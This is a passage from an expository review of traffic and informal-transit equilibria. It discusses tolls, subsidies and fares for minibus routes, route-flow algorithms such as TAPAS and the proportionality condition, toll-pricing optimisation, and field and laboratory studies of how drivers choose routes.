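1. Some best allocation has at most one route in the middle of its flat range. If two routes were partly filled, the planner could move drivers from one to the other without loss until one of them was full or empty.
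2. The planner takes a few drivers from the partly filled route and adds them to the routes that are exactly full. Those routes are now slightly overfull, and the loss is only the work that these few drivers were doing.
3. Transfers make all the used routes pay the same and the unused ones pay less.
4. In any other equilibrium, each route would have to pay what it pays in this one. The pay on an overfull route changes with any change in its number of drivers, so those numbers are fixed. Only one flat route is left, and it must take everyone else.

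For the 80 drivers, this means aiming for 60.6 on B and 19.4 on A. A toll of 0.76 on A and a subsidy of 0.24 on B make this the only equilibrium, with 678 riders. The price difference between the routes is 1, as with the earlier subsidy, but the city no longer has to spend 61 units of money. The budget balances only once drivers reach the equilibrium. If they were still evenly split, the city would collect about 21 more than it paid out.

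Jalota and Tsao concede that cross-subsidies would be hard to run because someone has to monitor which routes drivers work. Regulating fares is more familiar. For example, the Philippine transport regulator approves jeepney fares, and minibus associations in South Africa largely control their own fares.

Fares that just cover running costs allow the highest ridership but make every allocation an equilibrium. Jalota and Tsao judge fares by the worst equilibrium, so these fares could score very badly. They therefore add a small margin to each route's fare, chosen so that at the best allocation each used route pays the same small amount and each unused route pays less. Since these fares are below the most that riders would pay, riders are willing to queue, and the best allocation is the only equilibrium. Shrinking the margins brings ridership as close to the maximum as the planner likes. As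 with the rickshaw subsidy, a pessimistic planner can approach the best result but may never reach it.

These fares leave drivers almost unpaid. Suppose that today's fares of 30 on A and 12 on B are the most that riders would pay, and that riders value a minute of waiting at one unit of money and mind early and late arrival as before. With fares just above the running costs of 5 and 2, 20 drivers on A and 60 on B could serve about 708 riders, because lower fares persuade more people to travel outside the peak. To make this the only equilibrium, the city could add margins of about 0.19 on A and 0.10 on B to the running costs. Each driver would then earn 1 for the whole rush hour, compared with 100 today.

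Jalota and Tsao therefore extend the proof to drivers who insist on a minimum wage. For each route in use, the planner finds the lowest fare that pays this wage at the target allocation. The equilibrium is unique if all these fares are below the most that riders would pay. If the rickshaw drivers accept 99, fares of 29.62 and 11.90 lead to a single equilibrium, with 20 drivers on A, 60 on B and 680 riders. If they insist on 100, the lowest possible fares are the current ones, and there is a tie again.

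Even at a wage of 99, drivers have little incentive to switch. With 60 drivers on A and 20 on B, a driver on A would earn 98.5 and one on B 99.1. Drivers who ignored differences of less than 1% would have no reason to switch, although this allocation isn't an equilibrium. A planner who wanted a more reliable result would have to cut fares further, and drivers would earn less.

Fares are also less effective than cross-subsidies at raising drivers' total profit. Jalota and Tsao prove that when the planner chooses the fares, the best possible profit can still be up to twice the equilibrium profit. In the example of 100 drivers, the planner could cut the lucrative route's fare until 10 drivers there earned only 99 each. The other 90 would then be content with the ordinary route, but total profit would be 9,900, compared with 18,910 under the cross-subsidy. The lower fare gives the lucrative route's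 extra earnings to its passengers, whereas a toll lets the city collect them and share them among the drivers.

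## Computations on city networks

The toll and minibus examples had only a few routes, so all their equilibria could be listed. For a whole city, a planner relies on a computer program, which returns one of the many route flows that satisfy Wardrop's condition, depending on how it searches.

### How many routes an equilibrium uses

Ties between routes are common in city models because equilibrium makes the used routes equally fast. When the transport researcher Hillel Bar-Gera recovered the equilibrium routes for trips in the Chicago region, the most common number of routes per origin-destination pair was one. Some origin-destination pairs on the Chicago network have up to 2,000, and Xie and Nie (2019) found more than half a billion for a single pair. Even an ordinary network can have that many, because each pair of parallel links added in a row doubles the number of routes. Ten pairs of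 links gave 1,024 routes in an earlier example, and 29 would give about 537 million.

Boyce, Nie and colleagues (2010) report in *Field Test of a Method for Finding Consistent Route Flows*, a study for the US Federal Highway Administration, that the equilibrium route flows in Chicago's regional model can vary in 90,723,930 independent ways. Each independent way needs at least one route of its own, so the equilibria together must use more than 90 million routes.

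*Differences among route flow solutions for the user-equilibrium traffic assignment problem* compares 1,000 different route flows that all solve the same Chicago model. The equilibria in that model use 127,248 routes, so it must be much coarser than the regional one. Bar-Gera and Luzon, cited by Boyce and colleagues, studied the range that each route flow can take and found that the flows are effectively undetermined for most origin-destination pairs with more than one equilibrium route.

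### How an algorithm ends up at one route flow

The oldest widely used method is linear approximation, which Frank and Wolfe published in 1956 for a general class of problems. It first sends every trip along the route that is fastest on empty roads. It then recalculates the travel times, finds the new fastest routes and moves the same fraction of every flow onto them, choosing the fraction that lowers Beckmann's potential most. It repeats these steps until travel times on the used routes are nearly equal.

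In the river example, where two groups of 500 trips choose between two identical bridges, suppose the method first sends everyone over the north bridge. The south bridge is then faster for everyone, and the best step is to move half of each group there. Each group ends up with 250 trips on each bridge, which is also the maximum-entropy equilibrium.

This happens because the faster bridge is the same for both groups, and each step moves the same fraction of each group onto it. The groups' splits can differ when one of them has another option. Suppose both groups are evenly split between the bridges, and the trips from P to Q can also use a tunnel. If the tunnel is fastest for that group and the north bridge is fastest for the other, a step that moves 10% of each group's trips leaves the first group evenly divided between the bridges but divides the second 55 to 45 in favor of the north bridge.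 Linear approximation should therefore come close to proportionality, the condition that both groups split in the same ratio, but not always reach it.

The method converges slowly. Each step moves traffic everywhere at once, so it takes many steps to remove the last few trips from routes that are slightly too slow. Modellers measure the remaining error by the relative gap, which is roughly the share of total travel cost that travellers could save, at current costs, by switching to their lowest-cost routes.

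Faster methods work on one origin or one origin-destination pair at a time, so the order in which they handle these can affect the result. Suppose a program puts all the trips from P to Q on whichever bridge is faster, does the same for the trips from R to S, and then moves a few of the second group until the bridges take equal time. If the north bridge is 0.01 minutes faster when empty, all 500 trips from P to Q use it, and all but half a trip from R to S use the south bridge. If the south bridge is 0.01 minutes faster, the groups swap bridges. Changing the input by about one second thus moves 999 of the 1,000 trips to the other bridge, although the total on each bridge changes by only one. Under proportionality, half a trip from each group would move.

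Bar-Gera's algorithm TAPAS (Traffic Assignment by Paired Alternative Segments) is fast and produces proportional route flows. It finds pairs of segments that begin and end at the same two junctions and moves traffic from the slower segment to the faster one. It also adjusts the flows so that trips from each origin split between the two segments in the same proportions. Adjusting one pair can disturb another that shares some of its traffic, so the algorithm has to cycle through the pairs repeatedly.

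For trips from a single origin, Boyce and colleagues give a non-iterative formula. A route's share of trips is the product of its segments' shares at each place where alternatives rejoin. In their example, 200 vehicles pass through three pairs of alternative segments in a row, and the upper segments carry 150, 40 and 80 of them. The route that uses all three upper segments carries 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 6% of the vehicles, or 12.

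A program can also make these adjustments after finding the equilibrium by another method. Making them during the main search may help it find a suitable set of segment pairs, but Boyce and colleagues thought the two approaches needed further comparison.

### Tests of planning software

Boyce and colleagues recruited six collaborators from planning agencies, consultancies and a software company, who ran TAPAS alongside their usual programs on networks in Arizona, Philadelphia, the Seattle area and Ohio. The usual programs were CUBE, EMME, TransCAD and VISUM, the four leading ones in the United States. Three of the studies had one class of vehicle and three had two.

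The project team also tested all four programs on the Chicago network. For a single vehicle class, it compared TAPAS with three linear approximation methods and two faster methods. For cars and trucks as separate classes, it compared TAPAS with one method of each kind. The team examined which trips used a stretch of North Avenue and a stretch of Harlem Avenue, and how trips divided between two equally fast segments near North Avenue.

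The linear approximation methods unexpectedly gave roughly proportional flows. They also left small flows on routes that were too slow to belong to an equilibrium. As a result, the number of origin-destination pairs that appeared to use a given road differed greatly between programs, although the traffic involved was small.

The faster commercial methods of the time violated proportionality substantially. VISUM's route-based method often sent all the traffic of an origin-destination pair along one of two equal segments, chosen arbitrarily, much like the program in the bridge example. Two vehicle classes could split between the two segments in very different proportions. TAPAS split both classes in the same ratio, and its flows were almost perfectly proportional when it ran to high precision.

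Precision also affects results that are unique in theory. In the Ohio study, TAPAS solved the model more precisely than CUBE, and its estimate of a scheme's benefits was about 4% lower. A planner comparing two schemes could mistake a numerical discrepancy of this size for a real difference between them.

*User-equilibrium route flows and the condition of proportionality* compares three software tools on the Chicago network, with one class of vehicle and with several. According to Florian and Morosan, the paper's linear approximation runs stopped at a relative gap of one in ten thousand, and the results were close to proportional, but not close enough. They suspected that more precise runs would come closer.

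They therefore solved the Chicago model with cars and trucks to a gap of about two in a million, and compared the result with TAPAS flows at a gap below one in a trillion. The network had 1,790 zones, where trips start and end, and 39,018 links, 563 of them closed to trucks. Ordinary linear approximation took about 3.5 hours on a computer running 32 threads. A newer bi-conjugate variant chooses a better direction for each step and reached a gap of one in a million in 18 minutes. Both methods gave almost the same car and truck flows on each link as TAPAS.

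With heavier traffic, the faster variant took 32 and 51 minutes. The large flows still matched, but some of the small ones did not. Florian and Morosan also plotted how trips divided between one pair of alternative segments, and judged the proportionality "not perfect" but close enough. They judged agreement from plots, without a summary measure, and one pair of segments is a small sample of a city network. Their evidence is better for class flows, which they compared over the whole network.

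They have not proved that linear approximation always approaches maximum entropy. As long as the method keeps finding new routes for an origin-destination pair, the entropy of that pair's flows depends only on its demand and the step sizes. But the method may later return to a route it already uses, and entropy can then fall. In their example of 1,000 trips on three parallel roads, entropy fell at the fifth and seventh steps, although it ended at its equilibrium value. The example rules out a proof that relies on entropy rising at every step, but it doesn't show the method reaching a wrong equilibrium, because that network has only one.

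Commercial software has changed since the field test. TransCAD added an option to calculate proportional flows in September 2009, after the project team shared its early results. *Proportionality in route distribution*, in PTV Group's VISUM manual, explains that the bi-conjugate method gives proportional flows by default, while a faster method called LUCE does so only if the user selects an option. That option adds 20% to 50% to LUCE's running time and needs a gap of one in a million or smaller to identify tied segments reliably. PTV Group recommends it for analyses that use route flows, such as finding where the traffic on a road comes from, and considers it unnecessary for link volumes and travel times. Two planners who run LUCE on the same network and demand could therefore get different route flows if only one of them selects the option.

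These comparisons use TAPAS as the standard, so a program that agrees closely with it applies nearly the same selection rule. That agreement is not evidence that drivers in Chicago divide between equal segments in that way. Boyce and colleagues listed testing proportionality against real behaviour as future work.

### Setting tolls on test networks

A program that sets tolls has to compute the drivers' equilibrium as it searches. Anjos and Neto (2026), in *Single-level reformulations for network pricing under Wardrop equilibrium with separable affine costs*, look for the tolls that raise the most revenue from a chosen set of links. Each link's cost rises linearly with its traffic. Every trip has at least one toll-free route, which limits how much the operator can charge.

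Their exact method replaces the equilibrium condition with a single inequality. Let πₖ be a number no larger than the cost of any route open to pair k, tolls included. The method requires

total tolls paid + total travel cost ≤ Σₖ πₖ dₖ.

The left side is the total travel cost, and the right side is at most what that total would be, at the same costs, if everyone took a least-cost route. Like the variational inequality described earlier, the condition can hold only if nobody uses a higher-cost route.

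This leaves revenue as the one difficult calculation for the solver, a general-purpose optimisation program, because revenue is the product of unknown tolls and unknown flows. Beck, Labbé and Schmidt had earlier used a yes-or-no variable for each link and group of trips to record whether the link may lie on a cheapest route. A city model needs a great many of these variables.

Anjos and Neto compared the two methods on part of the Sioux Falls network, the full Sioux Falls network, and a network of Eastern Massachusetts. They varied the number of origin-destination pairs and placed tolls on two to ten links, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. They also tested two faster methods that list only some routes and add others when drivers would prefer them. These methods find good tolls but don't prove they are the best. The last column of the table covers the faster of these two.

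| Network | Junctions | Problems | Solved by Beck, Labbé and Schmidt's method | Solved by Anjos and Neto's exact method | Best known tolls found by the quick method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of Sioux Falls | 12 | 55 | 33 | 52 | 55 |
| Sioux Falls | 24 | 55 | 7 | 35 | 52 |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 74 | 60 | 0 | 26 | 59 |

"Solved" here means that the method found the best tolls and proved that none were better. The older method often found the best tolls without proving they were best. On the smallest network, it found them in 45 problems but proved they were best in only 33. On Eastern Massachusetts, it failed to find any valid tolls in 45 of the 60 problems, whereas the newer exact method always found some.

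The number of origin-destination pairs did not reliably predict how hard a problem was to solve. On the smallest network, the newer method solved a problem with 132 pairs and ten toll links in 28 seconds, but could not solve one with eight pairs and the same number of toll links in 30 minutes. The cap on tolls mattered more. The method solved all 55 problems with the cap at half its usual level, and 23 with no cap. A wider range of possible tolls gives the solver more combinations to rule out.

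The results also depend on choices the modellers made beforehand. Anjos and Neto followed Beck, Labbé and Schmidt in halving the travel cost of every toll link, which makes the toll roads attractive. With the original costs, the best revenue was typically about a quarter lower. The quick methods also depend on which routes they start with. When the quicker one started only with the routes drivers use at the highest tolls, it missed the best tolls in 11 of the 53 problems with a known answer, by up to 11%. Drivers avoid the toll roads at those prices, so the starting routes did not include the ones that bring in revenue.

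Anjos and Neto assume that drivers settle on the equilibrium with the most toll revenue, which is called optimistic selection. This assumption makes no difference on their test networks because every link's travel cost strictly rises with traffic. Toll revenue is therefore unique for given tolls, and a pessimistic planner would choose the same tolls. The assumption would matter if some roads had constant travel costs, which their method allows.

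Which trips use a link would also matter to a planner who cared about who pays. Suppose the north bridge in the river example has a toll worth one minute to every traveller. In equilibrium, 450 trips pay it, and anywhere from none to all of them could be trips from P to Q. Every such split raises the same revenue, so a computation that maximises total revenue doesn't distinguish between them. If a planner reported the split that the solver happened to return, it would look as definite as the revenue.

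### A minibus system in India

Jalota and Tsao applied their model to shared auto-rickshaws in Nalasopara, on the edge of Mumbai, where drivers serve 18 routes between a railway station and nearby neighbourhoods. Each vehicle carries four passengers. Jalota and Tsao got fares and journey times from a local charity and set running costs at 80% of the fare. They estimated from census data that about 90,000 people want to travel between 5 pm and midnight, when demand is highest.

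The data did not include the number of drivers, so the computations covered every level from 100 to 2,000. With up to about 1,300 drivers, the ratio of a planner's best total to the equilibrium total was mostly between 1.1 and 1.3 for drivers' profit, and between 1.1 and 1.4 for passengers carried. At equilibrium, drivers therefore usually earned 9% to 23% less than they could have, and carried 9% to 29% fewer passengers. Beyond 1,300 drivers, both ratios fell to one because there were enough vehicles to carry everyone.

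These losses are well below the theoretical worst cases, which are a ratio of 2 for profit and, when the highest margin is three times the lowest, 4 for passengers. Jalota and Tsao think 750 to 1,250 drivers is a realistic range because the model then gives each driver a profit of about 250 rupees, in line with reports from the town. The results changed little when they raised or lowered the estimated demand by up to 20%.

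They also let a planner set fares up to 25% above current levels, with 1,000 drivers who each had to earn at least 250 rupees. Fares that maximised ridership left drivers with little profit. Giving profit even a small weight in the planner's objective raised earnings substantially and reduced ridership only slightly. In a separate test that maximised ridership, guaranteeing drivers up to 450 rupees hardly reduced ridership. Higher guarantees reduced both ridership and total profit.

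Jalota and Tsao measure losses against the worst equilibrium, while Anjos and Neto use the opposite convention. Here too the choice should make no difference at current fares, because the equilibrium is unique when margins are positive and riders are willing to queue. The measured losses then come from drivers crowding onto lucrative routes.

However, the uniqueness depends on small differences in pay. Jalota and Tsao assume that riders give up the rickshaw if its cost rises by more than a quarter of the fare. For a fare of 20 rupees, that is 5 rupees, or two minutes of waiting at the assumed value of time. With their figures for how much riders dislike arriving early or late, full vehicles would run for at most about four minutes beyond the seven-hour peak. The driver who filled a route would therefore earn only about 1% less than the first driver on it.

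If drivers earn only about 1% more per minute on one route than on another, the model's split between the routes depends on that difference. Drivers who overlooked it could settle on a different split, and if the routes have different margins, the number of passengers would differ too. Finding out which split occurs would require counting the drivers on each route.

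## Observations of real drivers

Tie-breaking rules assume that drivers avoid clearly slower routes, and determine only how they divide among the rest. Researchers therefore need to know how close real drivers come to taking the quickest route before asking which rule they follow.

### Do drivers take the quickest route?

Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, put GPS recorders in the cars of commuters in Minneapolis–St. Paul in 2008. The recorders ran for up to 13 weeks, around the opening of a replacement for a bridge that had collapsed the year before. They recovered records of 25,157 trips by 143 of the 190 drivers. They estimated the speed on each road from the same cars and used these speeds to find the quickest route for each trip.

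About 34% of all trips, but only 13.5% of commutes, followed the quickest route exactly. On about half of all trips, the chosen route was less than 30 seconds slower than the quickest one, and on almost 90% it was less than five minutes slower. Based on the data, Zhu and Levinson reject the assumption that people take the shortest path. They point out that five minutes is about a fifth of the average commute in the area.

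For a study of ties, the time lost matters more than the share of exact matches, because a driver on one of two equally quick routes counts as a mismatch whenever the computer picks the other. Other features of the method also make drivers look worse at finding quick routes than they probably are. The speeds are averages over several weeks, so the computer's route may not have been the quickest on the day. A stop of under five minutes, such as to drop off a child, counts as part of the trip. On the other hand, Zhu and Levinson recruited people whom the new bridge was likely to affect, so some may still have been relearning their routes.

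If drivers ignore small differences in travel time, the equilibrium set grows. In the ten-unit example, where road A takes 10 + x minutes and road B takes 14 + x, exact equilibrium puts seven units on A. If nobody switches to save half a minute or less, A can carry anywhere from 6.75 to 7.25 units, and if the threshold is five minutes, from 4.5 to 9.5. Link flows are then no longer unique, even though both travel times strictly rise with traffic. Zhu and Levinson cite work by Lou and colleagues showing that tolls can make traffic worse when drivers tolerate large enough differences.

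*Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium* (Yildirimoglu and Kahraman, 2018) compared the routes of individual taxis with the total traffic they produced, using about 190,000 passenger trips from one weekday in Shenzhen, China. About 28% of the taxis took exactly the quickest route at the speeds recorded that day, and 38% came within 10% of it by length. The quickest routes on empty roads matched the taxis' routes about as often, so the individual routes give little evidence that drivers responded to congestion.

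The total traffic fitted much better. Yildirimoglu and Kahraman counted the trips through each junction and compared them with the counts expected if every taxi had taken the quickest route. The quickest routes at the recorded speeds accounted for 89% of the variation in traffic across junctions, compared with 75% for the quickest routes on empty roads. Much of this agreement comes from the trips' starting points and destinations, which are the same in every comparison, so the rise from 75% to 89% is a fairer measure of how drivers respond to congestion. The test took the actual speeds as given, so it doesn't show that a planning model would have forecast them.

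Yildirimoglu and Kahraman connect the contrast between routes and totals to the theory, in which link flows are unique but route flows are not. That may be part of the explanation, but unrelated mistakes by individual drivers would also cancel out in the totals.

A slower route can keep some of its traffic even when drivers have had months to learn. *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics* examines evening trips in Ann Arbor, Michigan, from March to May 2022. On one origin-destination pair, drivers could take a highway or local roads through downtown. The highway was faster on average, though its travel times varied slightly more. More drivers chose the highway, but some kept using the local roads. The logit model allows for this split, whereas in an exact user equilibrium nobody would use the slower route.

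### How taxi trips divide between paired segments

In *Testing the proportionality condition with taxi trajectory data*, Xie, Nie and Liu (2017) used more than 27 million route choices from taxi records to test whether real trips satisfy proportionality. They developed a method for finding pairs of alternative segments in the data, identified more than 300 valid pairs, and applied linear regression and chi-square tests to each. Up to 85% of the pairs satisfied proportionality at what they call a reasonable level of statistical significance.

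In the river example, a ranking that lets the P–Q trips choose first would fail any test of proportionality, because it sends each group over a different bridge. If most pairs of segments pass such a test, drivers don't generally sort themselves by origin and destination, and a planner who needs route flows for taxis has good reason to prefer maximum entropy to a route ranking.

Passing a chi-square test of proportionality is stronger evidence when the sample has more trips. The test compares the differences between groups with those that chance would produce. If 50 trips from one origin split 30 to 20 and 50 trips from another split 25 to 25, the test finds no significant difference between the 60% and 50% shares. With 1,000 trips from each origin and the same percentages, it would decisively reject proportionality.

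Proportional splits don't show that the segments were tied. Drivers who chose by the logit formula would split in the same ratio from every origin even if one segment were a minute slower, because the formula depends only on the difference in cost. The results could come from drivers splitting exact ties in the same ratio whatever their origin, or from drivers making small mistakes about unequal segments. Testing pairs of segments also does not check the higher-order conditions that maximum entropy requires.

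The most serious doubt is whether taxi drivers are representative of other drivers. One taxi driver may carry a passenger from P to Q and another from R to S an hour later, and will bring the same habits and knowledge to both trips. This makes proportionality much more likely than among commuters, who may know only the roads near their own homes. Taxi drivers can also have unusual reasons for choosing a route. Zhu and Levinson describe a study of 1,500 taxis in Nagoya, Japan, in which many trips to the airport used a toll road even when it was slower than the free alternatives.

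Li and colleagues, including Xie and Nie, add that observing that travellers collectively follow proportionality doesn't explain why any individual traveller behaves that way.

### Route-choice games in the laboratory

Researchers can use laboratory games to study how individuals choose among equally good routes. Players earn money according to their travel times, and the experimenter knows exactly when two routes tie. Dixit, Ortmann and colleagues (2017) note that transport research has instead relied heavily on surveys and interviews about past or hypothetical trips, in which respondents' answers have no consequences for them, and that large field studies are rare because they are expensive.

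In all three experiments in the table, students repeatedly chose routes in the same group. The students in each group shared one origin and chose at the same time.

- Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, used a main road and a side road.
- Qi, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating day-to-day route choices based on multi-scenario laboratory experiments. Part I*, used eight designs with parallel roads.
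- Mak, Gisches and Rapoport (2014), in *Route vs. Segment*, used a network of 12 links with overlapping routes.

| Experiment | Players per group | Groups | Rounds | Routes | Payoff in each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selten and colleagues | 18 | 12 | 200 | 2 | 40 minus travel time |
| Qi and colleagues | 16 or 24 | 17 | about 75 to 110 | 2 or 3 | fixed reward minus travel time |
| Mak and colleagues | 18 | 10 | 50 | 8 | 140 minus travel cost |

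In Selten and colleagues' game, the main road takes 6 + 2x minutes when x players use it, and the side road takes 12 + 3x. At equilibrium, 12 players use the main road and six use the side road, both roads take 30 minutes, and everyone earns 10 points. Any six of the 18 players can take the side road, so there are 18,564 equilibria that differ only in who goes where.

The number of players on the side road averaged 5.98 in the sessions where players saw only their own travel time, and 6.06 where they saw the times on both roads. But it kept fluctuating, with a standard deviation from round to round of between 1.5 and 1.9 in every session, and between four and five of the 18 players changed roads in an average round. With these travel times, fluctuations of that size reduced the average player's payoff by about 0.8 of the 10 points. Players who switched more often earned less, and only four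 of the 216 players never switched.

The players didn't choose by independent random draws either. In one equilibrium of the game, everyone picks the main road with a probability of 68%, which would produce 72% more switching than Selten and colleagues observed. About 44% of players tended to leave a road after a bad result, and 14% tended to do the opposite, perhaps because they expected others to leave.

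Qi and colleagues also found that average road use stayed steady while individual players kept switching. In one design, equilibrium puts 11 players on the first road and five on the second, and the observed averages were 10.9 and 5.1. From a fitted curve, they estimated that after a round in which both roads took equally long, a player on the first road had about a 17% chance of switching and a player on the second about 33%. At the equilibrium split, nearly two players move in each direction on average, so the totals barely change.

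Qi and colleagues take the difference between the 17% and 33% leaving rates as a sign that players become attached to some routes, possibly because they dislike the more variable travel times on the second road. A preference for reliability could be a real reason to rank one route above another. But the leaving rates don't establish that players have this preference, because the rates must differ for an uneven split to last. If a third of the players on each road left it, more would leave the busier road, and the split would drift towards eight players on each.

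Mak and colleagues tested whether players could coordinate on a harder network. In half of the groups, players committed to a whole route at the start. In the others, they chose one link at a time and saw how many players had reached each junction. At equilibrium, every player has a cost of 100 and earns 40 tokens (40 US cents). There are about 3.3 billion equilibria with the same number of players on each route. In both conditions, average flows came close to equilibrium early in the session.

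Mak and colleagues' network has a junction that players can enter by two links and leave by two others, like the one that made route flows ambiguous in the A–B–C example. But with the costs they chose, nobody uses one of the exits at equilibrium, so only one set of route flows is possible. The equilibrium route flows are unique in all three experiments. The experiments show that groups can reach equilibrium without anyone directing them, but they can't show which equilibrium route flows a group would settle on when several are possible.

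These games bear on rules that assign particular drivers to particular routes. Such a rule correctly describes an equilibrium, but the players didn't keep to fixed assignments. If commuters behave similarly, a forecast that the P–Q trips always use the north bridge would be wrong even if its total for every bridge were right. If the city put a toll on that bridge, many people would pay it on some days and avoid it on others, so a count of who pays on one day would exaggerate how unevenly the toll falls over a year.

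Real commuters may well switch routes less than the students in laboratory experiments do. Selten and colleagues fitted 200 trips into about an hour and a half, which leaves little time for habits to form. In their experiment, one player could also change a road's travel time by two or three minutes, while one car on a motorway has almost no effect.

Testing proportionality in the laboratory would require two groups of players who have different origins or destinations but choose between the same two roads. *Comparing AI and human decision-making mechanisms in daily collaborative experiments* partly meets this requirement, with nine players on one origin-destination pair and six on another over 40 simulated days. Both groups can use a shared expressway, but each starts on its own local road, so they don't face the same choice.

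### Drivers who work for fares

Taxi drivers looking for passengers, like minibus drivers, choose where to work. *Drivers learn city-scale dynamic equilibrium* (2020) compares the time that Manhattan drivers spent searching on each stretch of street with the revenue they earned there. The ratio of search time to revenue was similar on most stretches, which is roughly what equal payoffs would produce. Streets with little revenue had too many cabs for equal payoffs, and streets with very high revenue had too few, though errors in the estimated search times may account for some of the gap. Drivers thus appear to find the places that pay well, but the pattern doesn't show where they would go if two places paid the same.

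Minibus drivers often have less freedom to choose their routes. Jalota and Tsao cite work by Mbonu and Eaglin (2024) on how minibus associations divide territory and how this affects service. Where an association controls access to a route, membership can determine how many drivers work there, and the effect can be quite different from that of a ranking.

In the 80-driver case, suppose one association controls route A and has 50 members, and another controls route B and has 30. Every driver earns 100, and the system carries 500 riders. This is one of the equilibria of the original game, but no ranking of A and B would select it, because neither route is full.

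Territories can also keep drivers from reaching any equilibrium. With 70 members on A and 10 on B, drivers on A would earn more on B but are not allowed to work there. The system then carries only 340 riders, 100 fewer than in the worst equilibrium, so a planner who prepared for that equilibrium would still overestimate ridership.

A terminal queue that only decides whose turn is next on one route shares that route's passengers among its drivers, as the model already assumes, and doesn't affect how many drivers choose the route. If a dispatcher sends arriving drivers to A until it is full and only then to B, the queue works as a route ranking. A dispatcher who sent drivers to each route in turn would produce equal shares.

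Jalota and Tsao describe the research on informal transit as largely qualitative and based on case studies. Such studies can establish who controls a route, but testing for a ranking would also require counting the drivers on each route as the fleet grows, as in the earlier comparison of 80 and 85 drivers.
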